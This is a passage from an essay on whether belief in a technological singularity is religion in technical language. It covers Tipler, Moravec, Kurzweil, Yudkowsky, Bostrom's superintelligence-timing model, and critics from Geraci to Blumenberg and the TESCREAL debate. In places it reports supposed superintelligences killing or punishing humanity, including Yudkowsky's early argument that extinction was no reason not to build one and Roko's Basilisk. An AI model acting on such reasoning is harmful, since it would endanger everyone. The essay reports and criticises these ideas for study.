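2. By then, intelligent machines will have spread through all of it. They will steer the collapse so that some directions shrink faster than others, which gives them energy to use.
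3. The supply of energy grows without limit as the end approaches, so computers can carry out infinitely many operations in a finite time. Anyone living inside them would experience this as for ever.
4. A human brain has a finite number of possible states. A computer without limits can therefore run every possible human being, and so everyone who has ever lived.

Fitting endless computation into a finite time works like Chalmers's explosion of speed, in which any number of machine generations fit into a few years. Tipler's theory predicted that the universe would eventually collapse, which astronomers could check. In 1998 two teams found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, so on present evidence it will not collapse. Tipler replied that future life could reverse the expansion by annihilating matter, which makes the collapse depend on the beings who need it. The cosmologist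 George Ellis had already called Tipler's book "a masterpiece of pseudoscience" in a review for *Nature*.

### Moravec's operation and Kurzweil's epochs

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described a way for people to escape death by moving their minds into computers. He imagined a robot surgeon opening the skull of a conscious patient. The surgeon scans a thin layer of the brain and writes a program that imitates it. The patient can press a button to switch between the layer and the program. Once the patient notices no difference, the surgeon removes the layer and starts on the next. At the end the skull is empty, the mind is running on a computer, and the surgeon connects it to a new body. Moravec also toyed with simulating all the past inhabitants of the earth so that they could share in this immortality. Fedorov had wanted to resurrect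 the dead too, but by gathering the particles of their bodies.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil treated uploading as part of the history of the universe, which he divided into six epochs according to where information resides.

| Epoch | Where information resides |
|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | Atoms and molecules |
| 2. Biology | DNA |
| 3. Brains | Patterns of neurons |
| 4. Technology | Designs for hardware and software |
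| 5. Merger of technology and human intelligence | Brains and machines together |
| 6. The universe wakes up | Matter and energy everywhere |

In Kurzweil's sixth epoch, intelligence spreads from the earth and turns ordinary matter into computers. He wrote that evolution moves towards what people mean by God, gaining in knowledge, beauty and love, but never reaches it. He kept the scheme in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), where he places humanity in the fourth epoch, expects people to link their brains to computers in the 2030s, and still dates the singularity to 2045.

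*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), an account of Kurzweil's ideas that shares its title with Amodei's essay, explains the reasoning behind the date. Kurzweil believes in a "law of accelerating returns" and takes the exponential progress of technology as proof that the singularity is both inevitable and near. Trends can't prove that much, as the population curve of 1960 showed. Even if computers kept improving at the same rate, we still wouldn't know whether intelligence could fill a galaxy.

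Kurzweil's expectation of the Singularity has all five features of an eschatological one. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes its promise as "the dreams of the ancient religions", including eternal life. He disagrees with Kurzweil's timetable but considers him a "humane idealist", not a fanatic.

### Four premises and their weak points

These writers rely on some or all of four premises:

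1. Death and suffering have physical causes, so technology can remove them.
2. A person is a pattern, which a machine could preserve.
3. Religions named real needs that they could not meet.
4. The stakes are so large that even a small chance of success outweighs other goals.

The case for treating death as a physical problem is that ageing is damage to cells and tissues, and no law of nature forbids repairing it. But a cure for ageing would not abolish death. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have roughly a 0.07 per cent chance of dying each year, mostly from accidents and other external causes. If everyone kept that risk for life, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years, and half the population would die within 970 years of birth. Suffering would be even harder to abolish than death, because grief and humiliation depend on what happens between people. Altering the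 brain might stop people from feeling them, but many people would not call that a cure.

A very long life might also become a burden. Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that someone with a fixed character would eventually run out of things worth doing. In *Singularity Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky (2002) asked whether each equal step up in fun requires exponentially more intelligence. A reader in a forum thread on the *Journal of Consciousness Studies issue on the Singularity* used a similar argument against Tipler. If only a limited number of mental states are both recognisably ours and worth having, the resurrected would exhaust them given unlimited computing time, and could then choose to die.

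Moravec called the idea that a person is a pattern "pattern-identity". On this view, the process in the head and body is what matters, and "the rest is mere jelly". The idea has some everyday support, since the body replaces much of its material over the years and nobody thinks that the person has died.

Duplication is the main difficulty. Suppose a machine scans a woman's brain, starts running a copy of her mind, and leaves her unharmed. The copy remembers her childhood and claims her name. She and the copy are two people, so they can't both be the one person who walked in. If the technicians now kill her, it's hard to see how the copy's existence makes that better for her. Kurzweil, who calls himself a patternist, admits that a copy of him would not reconcile him to his own death. Moravec's operation avoids the problem by never running two complete minds at once. Yet it ends with the same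 program as a scan followed by the destruction of the brain, so its defenders have to explain why replacing the brain gradually makes the difference between surviving and dying.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that people should care about whether someone in the future will have their memories, character and intentions, not whether that person will be them. A copy would have all three. Philosophers who think that a person is a living animal reject this view, since the animal dies in the procedure. An experiment could not settle the disagreement, because the copy would remember going in and sincerely report having survived, whichever side was right.

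To bring back people who died long ago, someone would first have to find the pattern that made them who they were. Kurzweil has kept his father's letters and papers, and in his 2024 book he describes a chatbot that answers in his father's words. The chatbot may comfort him, but its resemblance to his father is not evidence that his father has come back.

Kurzweil also states the claim about religion most clearly. In a conversation with Bill Gates that he included in *The Singularity Is Near*, he agreed that people need a new religion. He said the old ones had mainly served to rationalise death, because until recently people could do little else about it. This explains why the hope of escaping death is old, but gives no reason to think that machines can fulfil it. Religions have also offered forgiveness, company and a way to face loss, which people would still need if they lived for 1,400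 years. Christian transhumanists avoid choosing between religion and technology by treating technology as one means of God's work.

In the argument from the stakes, a project's value is its benefit multiplied by its chance of success. A project might have one chance in a million of raising life expectancy from 40 further years to 1,400 for all 8.3 billion people now alive. Its expected benefit would be about 11 million years of life, equivalent to saving 280,000 people who have 40 years left, which few charities could match.

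The same multiplication can justify almost anything if someone promises a large enough benefit. Yudkowsky later named this problem "Pascal's mugging", after a stranger who demands a few dollars and claims that a vast number of lives depend on it. Nobody can measure a one-in-a-million chance of an unprecedented event. A project that might save everyone might also kill everyone, and an honest calculation has to include both possibilities. If the benefit is infinite, the method cannot rank plans, because every plan with any chance of success has the same infinite value.

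### Yudkowsky's interim meaning of life

In his late teens and early twenties, Yudkowsky was more openly messianic than any of these writers. Yudkowsky (1999) wrote in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* that humanity's role in the cosmos is "to become or create our successors". He thought technology would almost certainly transcend the human condition within the reader's lifetime, unless people destroyed themselves first. He argued that since nobody yet knew the meaning of life, its interim meaning was to build a superintelligence that could find out.

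He later reconstructed the argument that he had made in 1997, in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences:

1. Either life has a meaning or it has none.
2. If it has none, every outcome is worth zero, no action is better than another, and the possibility drops out of the calculation.
3. People should therefore act as if life has a meaning, even though they don't know what it is.
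4. Philosophers have failed to find it, so the problem is probably too hard for humans and needs a superintelligence.
5. If the superintelligence wiped out humanity, either that would be the right thing to do or nothing would be right, and neither case is a reason not to build it.

Behind this lay an assumption that he describes in another essay on Read the Sequences: superintelligence would necessarily bring "supermorality".

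Yudkowsky's hopes were as large as any in Fedorov. In *Dreams of Transcendence*, a mailing-list post of September 1999, he called the singularity the best hope for humanity. Its prize was "the Apotheosis", in which every human being would grow without limit, for ever. He used the same passage in *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000), a manifesto for activists. He noted that 150,000 people died every day, listed evils from child abuse to old age, and wrote that he was working to stop "All of it. Permanently." He wanted his four grandparents to stay alive until the Apotheosis. He also thought nanotechnology would lead to a short, planet-wide war, so superintelligence had to come first.

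Yet the same manifesto defines the singularity as a natural, "non-mystical" event. Yudkowsky welcomed help from people who identified it with Armageddon but asked them to keep quiet about the belief, and he asked anyone who wanted Armageddon itself to use the name "Armageddonist". He wrote that the Apotheosis could never be a promise, and that superintelligences might instead break people up for their atoms. The salvation he expected was final, total and imminent, but he did not think it was inevitable.

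He also cared more about causing the singularity than about his own survival. In *Re: Artilects & stuff*, another post from 1999, he gave 20 "emotional points" to causing the singularity and dying in it, and 5 to uploading himself and living for ever. He rejected another participant's infinite score for the endless life.

Yudkowsky's doubts began in 2000, as he recounts in *That Tiny Note of Discord*. It occurred to him that some people, presumably including Brian Atkins, who funded his institute, might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life had no meaning. He therefore tried to specify a fallback morality that programmers could build into the machine. This required him to work out the details, and he could no longer assume that a clever enough machine would find out what was right and do it.

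He came to think that the 1997 argument was wrong. Equally good outcomes cancel out of the calculation whether each is worth zero or 100, so the trick had nothing to do with meaning. He had also confused what is right with whatever would compel any possible mind to act. His worst mistake, he thought, was to spare his own position the scrutiny he gave everyone else's. This is his own account, written years later, and he warns that memory is unreliable, but the published texts support the direction of the change. In his 2001 revision of the *Principles*, he already admits that "Friendly AI" has complicated his faith in the kindness of superior minds. He now argues that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone.

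Eliezer Yudkowsky dropped the messianic argument because he found a flaw in it, not because a prophecy had failed. In an interview with the journalist John Horgan for Scientific American, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he said that he was not religious and that humanity should admit religion was a mistake and move on.

### Churches for a future god

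A few enthusiasts have founded churches. Anthony Levandowski, a self-driving car engineer, set up Way of the Future in California in 2015 for the worship of a god based on AI. Two years later he told *Wired* that "god" was the right word for something a billion times smarter than the smartest human, and asked, "what else are you going to call it?" Wendland (2022), in *Dürfen Maschinen denken (können)?*, a talk at a German Catholic assembly, describes the founding idea as a bargain in which believers would worship the machine but also remind it that they had built it and expected something in return. That assumes the machine would feel gratitude, a human trait that nobody knows how to guarantee in a machine. Levandowski closed the church after about five years and gave its remaining funds to charity, but in 2023 he said he was reviving it.

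Giulio Prisco, an Italian physicist and computer scientist, started the Turing Church around 2010 as an online community. It has no building or clergy, and its name puns on the Church–Turing thesis, a principle about what computers can calculate. Prisco hopes that humanity's descendants will travel to the stars, become godlike or meet beings who already are, and use a physics not yet known to bring back the dead. He acknowledges Fedorov as a forerunner. Prisco's hope has no deadline, and no foreseeable observation could refute it. By contrast, outsiders could one day check whether Levandowski's god had arrived, because it would run in a data centre and might come within decades.

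### Bostrom's calculation

Nick Bostrom defends a similar hope without religious language. In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people now alive should want superintelligence to arrive. He sets aside theology, simulated worlds and digital minds as important but "arcane". He opens by replying to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects superintelligence to cure diseases and restore the old to youthful health. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it.

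His simplest model uses the life expectancies given above, 40 further years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the cure for ageing. If superintelligence raised people's remaining life expectancy by only 20 years, to 60, the limit would fall to 33 per cent. Bostrom avoids the dispute about copies because his calculation assumes that people stay in their bodies and eventually die, rather than being uploaded.

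The simple model includes only two options, launching now or never. The answer changes if waiting can make the launch safer. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.75 per cent of the world's population. By a rough count of lives, a year's delay is worth it if it cuts the chance of killing everyone by more than about 0.75 percentage points. A smaller reduction is enough if the launch would probably have failed anyway, because those who died waiting would have lost less.

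Bostrom's fuller models add a preference for earlier benefits, an improved quality of life, and most people's unwillingness to risk their lives on a coin toss for twice as many years. In these models, launching as soon as possible is usually best when the initial risk is low. When it is higher, the best delay is usually a few years, unless the risk is very high and safety research is slow. He expects safety research to advance fastest just after developers have a system capable of general intelligence, because they can then study it directly. In many cases he therefore recommends reaching that point quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Giving extra weight to the worst-off shortens the timetable further, since the old and the sick have less to lose and less time to wait.

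Yudkowsky had made much the same case for speed in 2000. He, too, counted the daily deaths, and he warned that enforced delay would hand the technology to rogue states and terrorists. Bostrom likewise lists work moving to "less scrupulous actors" among the dangers of a badly designed pause. The treatment of the risk has changed, however. In 1997 Yudkowsky had argued that human extinction was no reason to hold back, whereas Bostrom counts it as the main downside in his calculation. Bostrom returns to the older tone once, when he imagines a world "teeming with marvels" and asks whether we would not rather "all be like children again", an image also found in the Gospels.

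The calculation assumes that only superintelligence will cure ageing soon and that only people now alive count. A critic can reject either assumption. Bostrom concedes that people could reasonably wait much longer if effective therapies came from elsewhere. In an opening note to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned a second analysis, from the standpoint of reducing extinction risk, but left it for future work that "might never get done". If future generations also count, a small reduction in that risk could justify a very long delay.

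Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A commenter in the forum discussion predicted that people would quote the surgery metaphor to support speed and forget the moral problems that the calculation leaves out. Bostrom replied that he does not hold the purely person-affecting view, all things considered, and was working out what one part of a more complex ethics implies. He also said that the 97 per cent figure marks only the point at which life expectancy stops rising, not how much risk is acceptable. That is a fair reading of the mathematics, but the table of these limits in his paper is headed "Acceptable AI-risk".

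## The case that singularity belief is religion in technical language

Bostrom keeps theology out of his calculation, but many critics think singularity belief is still religious belief in a different vocabulary. They make two arguments, often together. The structural argument is that singularity belief has the same parts as an apocalyptic story. The genealogical argument is that it developed from Christian hopes. Either could be true without the other, since similar beliefs can arise independently and a belief can come to look very different from its source.

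### Geraci's three elements

The best-known version of the structural argument is in *Apocalyptic AI*, by the scholar of religion Geraci (2008). He found three elements in early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation within the world, desire for a heavenly new world, and the transformation of humans so that they can live there in purified bodies. A later article, *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010), lists his ancient sources, which include Revelation, Paul's letters and Jewish works such as 4 Ezra. His main modern sources are four books, two by Moravec and two by Kurzweil.

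In the ancient texts, good people suffer because evil rules the world, while in Moravec and Kurzweil, people suffer because they have bodies, which make them learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades of thinking. Moravec called the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of personal death. Geraci sees a dualism here in which the mind has value and the body holds it back.

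Cyberspace corresponds to the heavenly world. Kurzweil wrote that people "don't always need real bodies", since a virtual body would do in a virtual environment. Moravec expected robots to spread through the universe and leave behind "a subtler world, with less action and even more thought". Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, add that the change comes in two stages, as in Revelation. Machines first create a paradise on earth, which corresponds to the thousand-year reign of Christ. Then they replace biological life altogether, as the New Jerusalem replaces the old earth.

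Paul told the Corinthians that the dead would rise in new, "imperishable" bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil replace these bodies with uploaded minds, which copying would protect from death, and with simulated ancestors. Both the ancient and the modern texts treat the outcome as certain, but the modern ones hold that evolution or the law of accelerating returns, rather than God, fixes the course of events.

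For these four books the match is close. The three elements alone would prove little, because an emigrant who hated his village, dreamed of America and hoped to become a new man there had all of them. Geraci's comparison is convincing because of details that few emigrants shared, such as the expectation of raising the dead or waking up the universe. The comparison is weakest on judgement. The sociologist Hughes (2012), in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, finds damnation in Moravec's warning that an entity that can't keep up with its neighbours "is likely to be eaten". But that entity would be eaten for being slow, not for sinning, so the warning sounds more like natural selection than the judgement in Revelation.

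Geraci also notes exceptions. The engineer Kevin Warwick expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies, and the AI researcher David Levy does not say exactly what will happen to people.

In 2010 Geraci claimed that these beliefs not only resemble Judaeo-Christian apocalypticism but are "the result of" it. To support this, he draws a comparison with Japan, where Shinto priests performed rituals for new factory robots and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. Geraci infers that a culture's religion shapes what people expect of machines. That is plausible, but Japan and the United States differ in much besides religion. He also concedes that nobody could have predicted, from studying ancient Christianity, that people would wish to upload their minds.

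Geraci's evidence of the books' influence also needs care. In his survey of robotics enthusiasts, 30 per cent had read at least one of the books, but they did not necessarily believe what they read. He also counts a special report on the singularity in *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine, as a sign of the movement's growing presence, although most of its contributors thought the event was far off or impossible. Syed Mustafa Ali, another contributor to the symposium that Geraci and Robinson introduced, objects that Geraci's account leaves out the history of race and colonialism.

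### Thelot's six stages

*The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026), an essay for the Social Science Research Council, presents the pattern as a sequence of six stages. The table gives the religious and AI versions of each stage. The last column, which is not in the essay, names the people in the AI debate who hold each belief.

| Stage | Religious version | AI version | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soiled state | The world is corrupt | Human bodies and minds are flawed | Transhumanists |
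| Prophecy | A warning of cataclysm | A promise that AI will free people from their bodies | Salvation writers |
| Tribulation | War, famine or collapse | Lost jobs and social upheaval | People of all views |
| Existential risk | Humanity's survival is at stake | Superintelligence with the wrong goals could end humanity | Mainly pessimists |
| Intervention | A god or saviour steps in | A researcher makes superintelligence share human values | Safety researchers |
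| Utopia | A perfect order begins | Abundance, space settlement and digital life | Optimists |

Few people believe in the whole sequence of promise, danger and utopia. Kurzweil describes the promise and the utopia, while Yudkowsky now warns of the danger. Christians who believe in the Great Tribulation expect the kingdom to follow it, whereas in the AI debate extinction and utopia are alternatives, because extinction would leave nobody to enjoy the abundance. Thelot writes that in both narratives the cataclysm is "not only inevitable but necessary" for paradise. But people who fear extinction by AI think it would prevent any paradise, and most of them campaign to stop it.

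The stages are also broad enough to cover real emergencies. Thelot's example of a secular intervention is a team of scientists who divert an asteroid at the last second. In 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid as a test. If astronomers found one on course for the earth, their announcement would count as the prophecy and the existential risk, and a successful mission would count as the intervention. Thelot concludes that the AI warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties", but a pattern that also fits a real asteroid threat can't establish that by itself.

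Thelot makes a stronger case when asking who gets saved. Apocalyptic stories usually divide people into the chosen and the rest, and Thelot expects that only those who can afford the technology will escape their bodies or their planet. Hughes likewise thinks that most "Singularitarians", people who expect and welcome the singularity, count themselves among the lucky few who will merge with superintelligence.

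Singularitarians have answered the comparison with the Rapture. Hughes quotes a list of differences from Wikipedia, presumably written by a singularitarian. According to the list, the singularity's outcome is uncertain and depends on human action, insiders get no privilege, and unbelievers suffer no revenge. The first two differences don't apply to the view of Kurzweil, who calls the singularity inevitable, but they do apply to that of Yudkowsky in 2000, who did not think a good outcome was guaranteed.

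### How far the pattern fits the transition view

The apocalyptic pattern is a poor fit for most singularity writers who expect civilisation to go on, which counts against the claim that all singularity talk is apocalyptic. Hanson's account of growth modes includes no complaint about the present world and no promise of new bodies, and his fast-growing economy could give way to another mode. Chalmers discusses uploading, but he asks whether anyone would survive it. MacAskill and Moorhouse foresee a dangerous decade that could be read as a tribulation, but they expect political problems at the end of it.

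Amodei comes closest to the religious pattern. He wants to abolish most disease, and a doubled lifespan is a modest version of a new body. But in his account, patients still live in the old world, with its clinical trials and laws.

Geraci's evidence supports the conclusion that Moravec, Kurzweil and their followers hold a belief with an apocalyptic structure. He does not extend this claim to Western robotics research as a whole, which he says, for the most part, does not and cannot depend on apocalyptic promises.

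### Noble's history of invention

*The Religion of Technology* (1997), by the historian David Noble, makes the fullest case for a religious ancestry, beginning with the ninth-century philosopher John Scotus Eriugena. Earlier theologians had mostly treated the practical crafts as part of a fallen world and irrelevant to salvation. Eriugena taught that the crafts belonged to humanity's original likeness to God, which the Fall had dimmed. He held that people could partly recover this likeness by effort, so improving a mill or a plough could count as religious work.

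In the twelfth century the abbot Joachim of Fiore divided history into the ages of the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit, and expected the third to begin soon, on earth. Some of his readers took advances in knowledge as signs that it was coming. In the seventeenth century Francis Bacon hoped that science would restore the command over nature that Adam had lost. Noble traced this hope through to nuclear weapons, spaceflight, genetic engineering and AI, where he saw the old wish to free an immortal mind from its body.

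Noble showed that many European inventors and scientists had religious reasons for their work and openly gave them. That does not show that religion produced the inventions, because almost everyone in medieval Europe was Christian and gave Christian reasons for most things, including war. Chinese inventors discovered gunpowder in Eriugena's century without any doctrine of Adam's fall. The evidence is also weaker for the twentieth century, because many AI researchers were not believers. Noble could answer that they absorbed the hope from the culture around them, but then he could not use their own statements to prove the connection.

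The connection to religion is easy to document for some writers of the salvation view, such as Fedorov and Teilhard. Hughes also includes the futurist John Smart, who compares his "Global Brain", a worldwide union of people and machines, to Teilhard's noosphere.

The idea of an intelligence explosion also has sources that do not depend on the resurrection of the dead. *The Technological Singularity*, a master's thesis by Stephens (2015), names the Victorian writer Samuel Butler, who applied Darwin's theory to machines and imagined them overtaking people. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, the chapter on Kurzweil in *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science writer Adam Becker looks to science fiction and finds computers designing better computers in a 1932 story by John W. Campbell. In Isaac Asimov's *The Evitable Conflict* (1950), mathematicians build a robot brain that helps them design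 a more complicated one, and after ten such steps nobody can understand the result. I. J. Good first wrote about a machine that did its own programming in 1951.

### Progress as secularised providence

In *Meaning in History* (1949), the German philosopher Karl Löwith argued that the ancient Greeks saw history as a cycle of rise and decline, while Jews and Christians saw it as moving toward a goal set by God. In his view, Condorcet, Marx and other modern thinkers still believed that history had a goal but no longer believed that God had set it, so progress took over the role of providence. In Marx's version, the working class replaced the chosen people and the revolution replaced the Last Judgement.

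Löwith held that Christianity promised salvation from history and never promised that history would improve. He thought modern believers in progress had borrowed a confidence about the future that only belief in God could justify. Kurzweil's six epochs are open to the same objection, since they end with a universe that "wakes up" although nothing in physics makes that a goal.

In *The New Science of Politics* (1952), the political philosopher Eric Voegelin drew on a similar history to condemn attempts to "immanentize the eschaton", which means trying to bring about within history, by human effort, the fulfilment that Christians expect beyond it. He traced this error to Joachim's third age and blamed it for communism and Nazism. He called it "Gnostic", after ancient sects who believed that secret knowledge would save them.

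Gilman applied the charge to AI companies in September 2026, in the week when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". Gilman describes Silicon Valley's talk about AI as an "illiterate recapitulation" of the error Voegelin diagnosed. He argues that "a small caste of initiates" believes it is overseeing a technical process that will soon deliver the last judgement, whether they expect abundance or extinction.

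The diagnosis fits the people who backed Coxon much less well than it fits executives who promise abundance and trust only themselves to build it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction this decade above 10 per cent, which is alarming but is not a claim to know how history ends. His colleague Samuel Marks blamed competition, because each company fears that its rivals will go ahead if it stops. Marks also said that the people closest to the technology are the most alarmed. Gilman could call that the knowledge of initiates, but engineers who had found cracks in a bridge would also be more alarmed than people who knew less about it.

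Voegelin's category is also very broad. He put Puritans, liberals, Marxists and Nazis in it, so it is hard to predict what a group will do from its membership alone. He later accepted that Gnosticism was only one of several sources of modern political faith.

### Blumenberg's reply

Hans Blumenberg, another German philosopher, answered Löwith in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966). He thought that people who spoke of "secularised" ideas were in effect accusing modern thinkers of stealing from the Church. To prove this, they would have to identify the stolen goods and show that the Church had owned them and that somebody took them.

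Blumenberg argued that people who see progress as secularized eschatology can't identify what it took from religion, because eschatology is about an event that breaks into history from outside, while progress extends into the future something already happening within history. He thought modern people had learned the idea of progress from experience. Astronomers found that they could correct ancient theories with observations collected over many generations, and writers began to question the belief that nobody could surpass the ancients.

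To explain why progress so often sounds like salvation, Blumenberg argued that Christianity had taught people to ask what history as a whole was for. When the Christian answer lost authority, people kept asking the question, and thinkers stretched the modest idea of progress until it seemed to answer it. Through this process, which he called "reoccupation", progress could come to resemble salvation without being a Christian idea.

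Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is an example of such stretching. In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year. Kurzweil extended the pattern to all technology, then back to the origin of life and forward to the fate of the universe. Becker shows that the evidence for this is weak. Kurzweil's list of milestones leaves out Newton's physics, the germ theory of disease and the railway, which do not fit the curve. Recent events also crowd together on his chart partly because people remember more of the recent past. Even for chips, keeping up the same rate of doubling took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

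Becker reads Kurzweil's talk of inevitability as part of an "ideology of technological salvation", which offers both transcendence and control. He makes a strong case that Kurzweil is overconfident, but most of his evidence concerns chips, brains and nanotechnology, so it counts against the forecast but does not show that the belief has a religious origin. Some of his scepticism is also out of date. He quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who warned in 2024 that another "AI winter", a long stall in progress, might be imminent, but none has come.

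Blumenberg's distinction between progress within history and intervention from outside it does not clearly fit every account of the singularity. An intelligence explosion would start in a laboratory, inside history, so it would count as progress. Yet Vinge's "wall across the future", beyond which we can't predict, makes the result look like something from outside. Löwith and Blumenberg both predict that modern hopes will resemble Christian ones, so further resemblances can't show which of them is right. The question can be settled for individual writers by using letters, reading lists and borrowed terms to trace whether their ideas came from Christian sources.

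### Hughes's typology and the TESCREAL dispute

Hughes traces transhumanism through a longer and less Christian history. In the epic of Gilgamesh, a king searches for immortality and fails. A Buddhist text describes a future kingdom without war or want, where people live for 80,000 years. Bacon's *New Atlantis* (1626) describes scientists who work to prolong life, slow ageing and make new species. Condorcet and William Godwin expected people to conquer death through reason. If Babylonians and Buddhists had such hopes, Christianity can't be their only source, though the Western versions may have taken their narrative from it.

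Hughes also distinguishes between kinds of believer that other critics group together. Kurzweil is an optimist, who once published a joke photograph of himself as a street prophet of the end times. The computer scientist Hugo de Garis expects catastrophe. Hughes calls Yudkowsky's institute "messianic" because a small group there hoped to build a friendly machine that would protect humanity from a hostile one. In an earlier essay, whose abstract appears in the blog post *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism* (2008), he argued that each type of millennialism has its own bias, such as exaggerating catastrophic risks, underrating them or giving in to fatalism. This typology is more useful than a single label because readers can check each writer for a specific bias.

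The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres propose a different ancestor. They trace the race to build artificial general intelligence to eugenics, the movement to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. Gebru and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL in 2023 for seven overlapping movements:

- transhumanism
- Extropianism, its libertarian branch
- singularitarianism
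- cosmism, which looks forward to digital minds spreading through space
- rationalism, the movement around the forum LessWrong
- effective altruism, which tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources
- longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future

In a paper published in *First Monday* in April 2024, Gebru and Torres argue that racism, ableism and other attitudes of the old eugenicists remain widespread in the movement to build artificial general intelligence. DAIR, Gebru's research institute, presents the paper on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle* as an explanation of how general intelligence became a dominant goal in AI. Jaiswal's (2025) summary in *The TESCREAL Bundle* stresses the practical objection that a system with "undefined" uses can't be made safe. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead.

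The paper's clearest link between transhumanism and eugenics is Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" and was also a president of the British Eugenics Society. The later movements also overlap. Becker notes that Bostrom wrote often on the Extropians' mailing list in the 1990s and co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. But these connections do not show that today's engineers think as Huxley did. Globaia, an educational organisation that has published a digest of the paper, acknowledges that many people who work on AI do not know how close they are to these ideologies.

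James Hughes and Eli Sennesh replied in 2023, before the journal version appeared. In *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, they argued that the acronym lumps together contradictory philosophies and makes them look like a plot. Hughes had described such disagreements among transhumanists in 2012. Extropians wanted markets without a state, while left-wing transhumanists wanted public health care to pay for enhancement. In his surveys of the World Transhumanist Association, the left outnumbered conservatives and libertarians two to one. He had also answered the charge of eugenics, writing that almost all transhumanists insist on reproductive freedom. He wrote that they look back to the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, who rejected the eugenicists' authoritarianism and wanted people to choose their own traits.

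Hughes is defending a movement he helped to lead, but he and Sennesh are right that TESCREAL is not one doctrine. Their reply is weaker against the claim of a shared network. By Hughes's own account, libertarians and Singularitarians pushed the left off the association's board in 2009, so all three groups had belonged to the same organisation.

### The fear of death as a common cause

Singularity belief may resemble religion for a simpler reason than descent from it. In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, an article adapted from his book *Tech Agnostic*, Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, argues that tech culture keeps repeating religious patterns because people evolved them to cope with anxiety about life, death and the future. If he is right, engineers could arrive at the idea of resurrection without inheriting it from religion.

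Kurzweil's life fits this explanation. His father died of a heart attack at 57, when Kurzweil was 22, and Becker reports that Kurzweil traces his interest in future technology to that death. A grieving son can want his father back without any influence from the Book of Revelation, although growing up in a culture full of resurrection stories may have helped Kurzweil imagine how it could happen.

Epstein's examples vary in quality. Levandowski's church was openly religious but small. Epstein thinks Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment that a user named Roko posted on LessWrong, had more influence. In outline, a future superintelligence wants to do as much good as possible, so it would have wanted to exist sooner. To make people hurry, it might punish anyone who knew it could exist and did not help to build it. Yudkowsky banned discussion of the idea and said it had harmed some readers. The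 punishment closely resembles hell, but a frightening argument on a forum does not make its readers a congregation, and Epstein allows that many who discuss such things may be joking.

His best example is Lincoln Cannon, a leading Mormon transhumanist. Asked about the resurrection of the dead and the singularity, Cannon told him, "In my mind they're the same thing." The Mormon Transhumanist Association has published its own list of parallels, which pairs the Millennium with the singularity, and transfiguration with the use of technology to improve bodies. Cannon's belief is clearly religious, and he does not disguise it in technical language.

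Levandowski is not typical, however. In the World Transhumanist Association's 2007 survey, about two-thirds of members called themselves atheist, agnostic or otherwise non-religious, and 8 per cent called themselves Christian. More than nine in ten expected progress to come from human accomplishment rather than divine intervention. Geraci would still call their groups religious, because he uses the historian David Chidester's definition of religion as the negotiation of what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. That definition is broad enough to include some secular philosophy. A narrower definition that requires worship or a god would include Levandowski's church but exclude most transhumanists.

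## The theological case that it is a false salvation

Secular critics usually treat the religious form of singularity belief as a flaw. Theologians can't object on that ground, because they share much of the hope. They accept the desire for a final fulfilment but reject the belief that anyone can engineer it. Voegelin condemned political attempts to bring about such a fulfilment within history, and in 2026 two Catholic texts raised a similar objection to technological attempts.

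The first was *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* ("Where are you going, humanity?") by the International Theological Commission, a group of theologians who advise the Vatican. The commission's president authorised its publication in February with the pope's approval. Leo XIV (2026) took up the same subject in May in *Magnifica Humanitas*. His letter is an encyclical, a form popes use for major teaching, so it has more authority than the commission's study, which it quotes.

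Many secular critics doubt that the technology will work, but the theologians can accept that it might. The International Theological Commission calls general AI a distant goal and expects it to depend on quantum processors, although today's most capable systems run on conventional chips. This mistake barely weakens its argument, because the commission would object to the promise of salvation even if the machines did everything their builders hoped.

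### Becoming more than human

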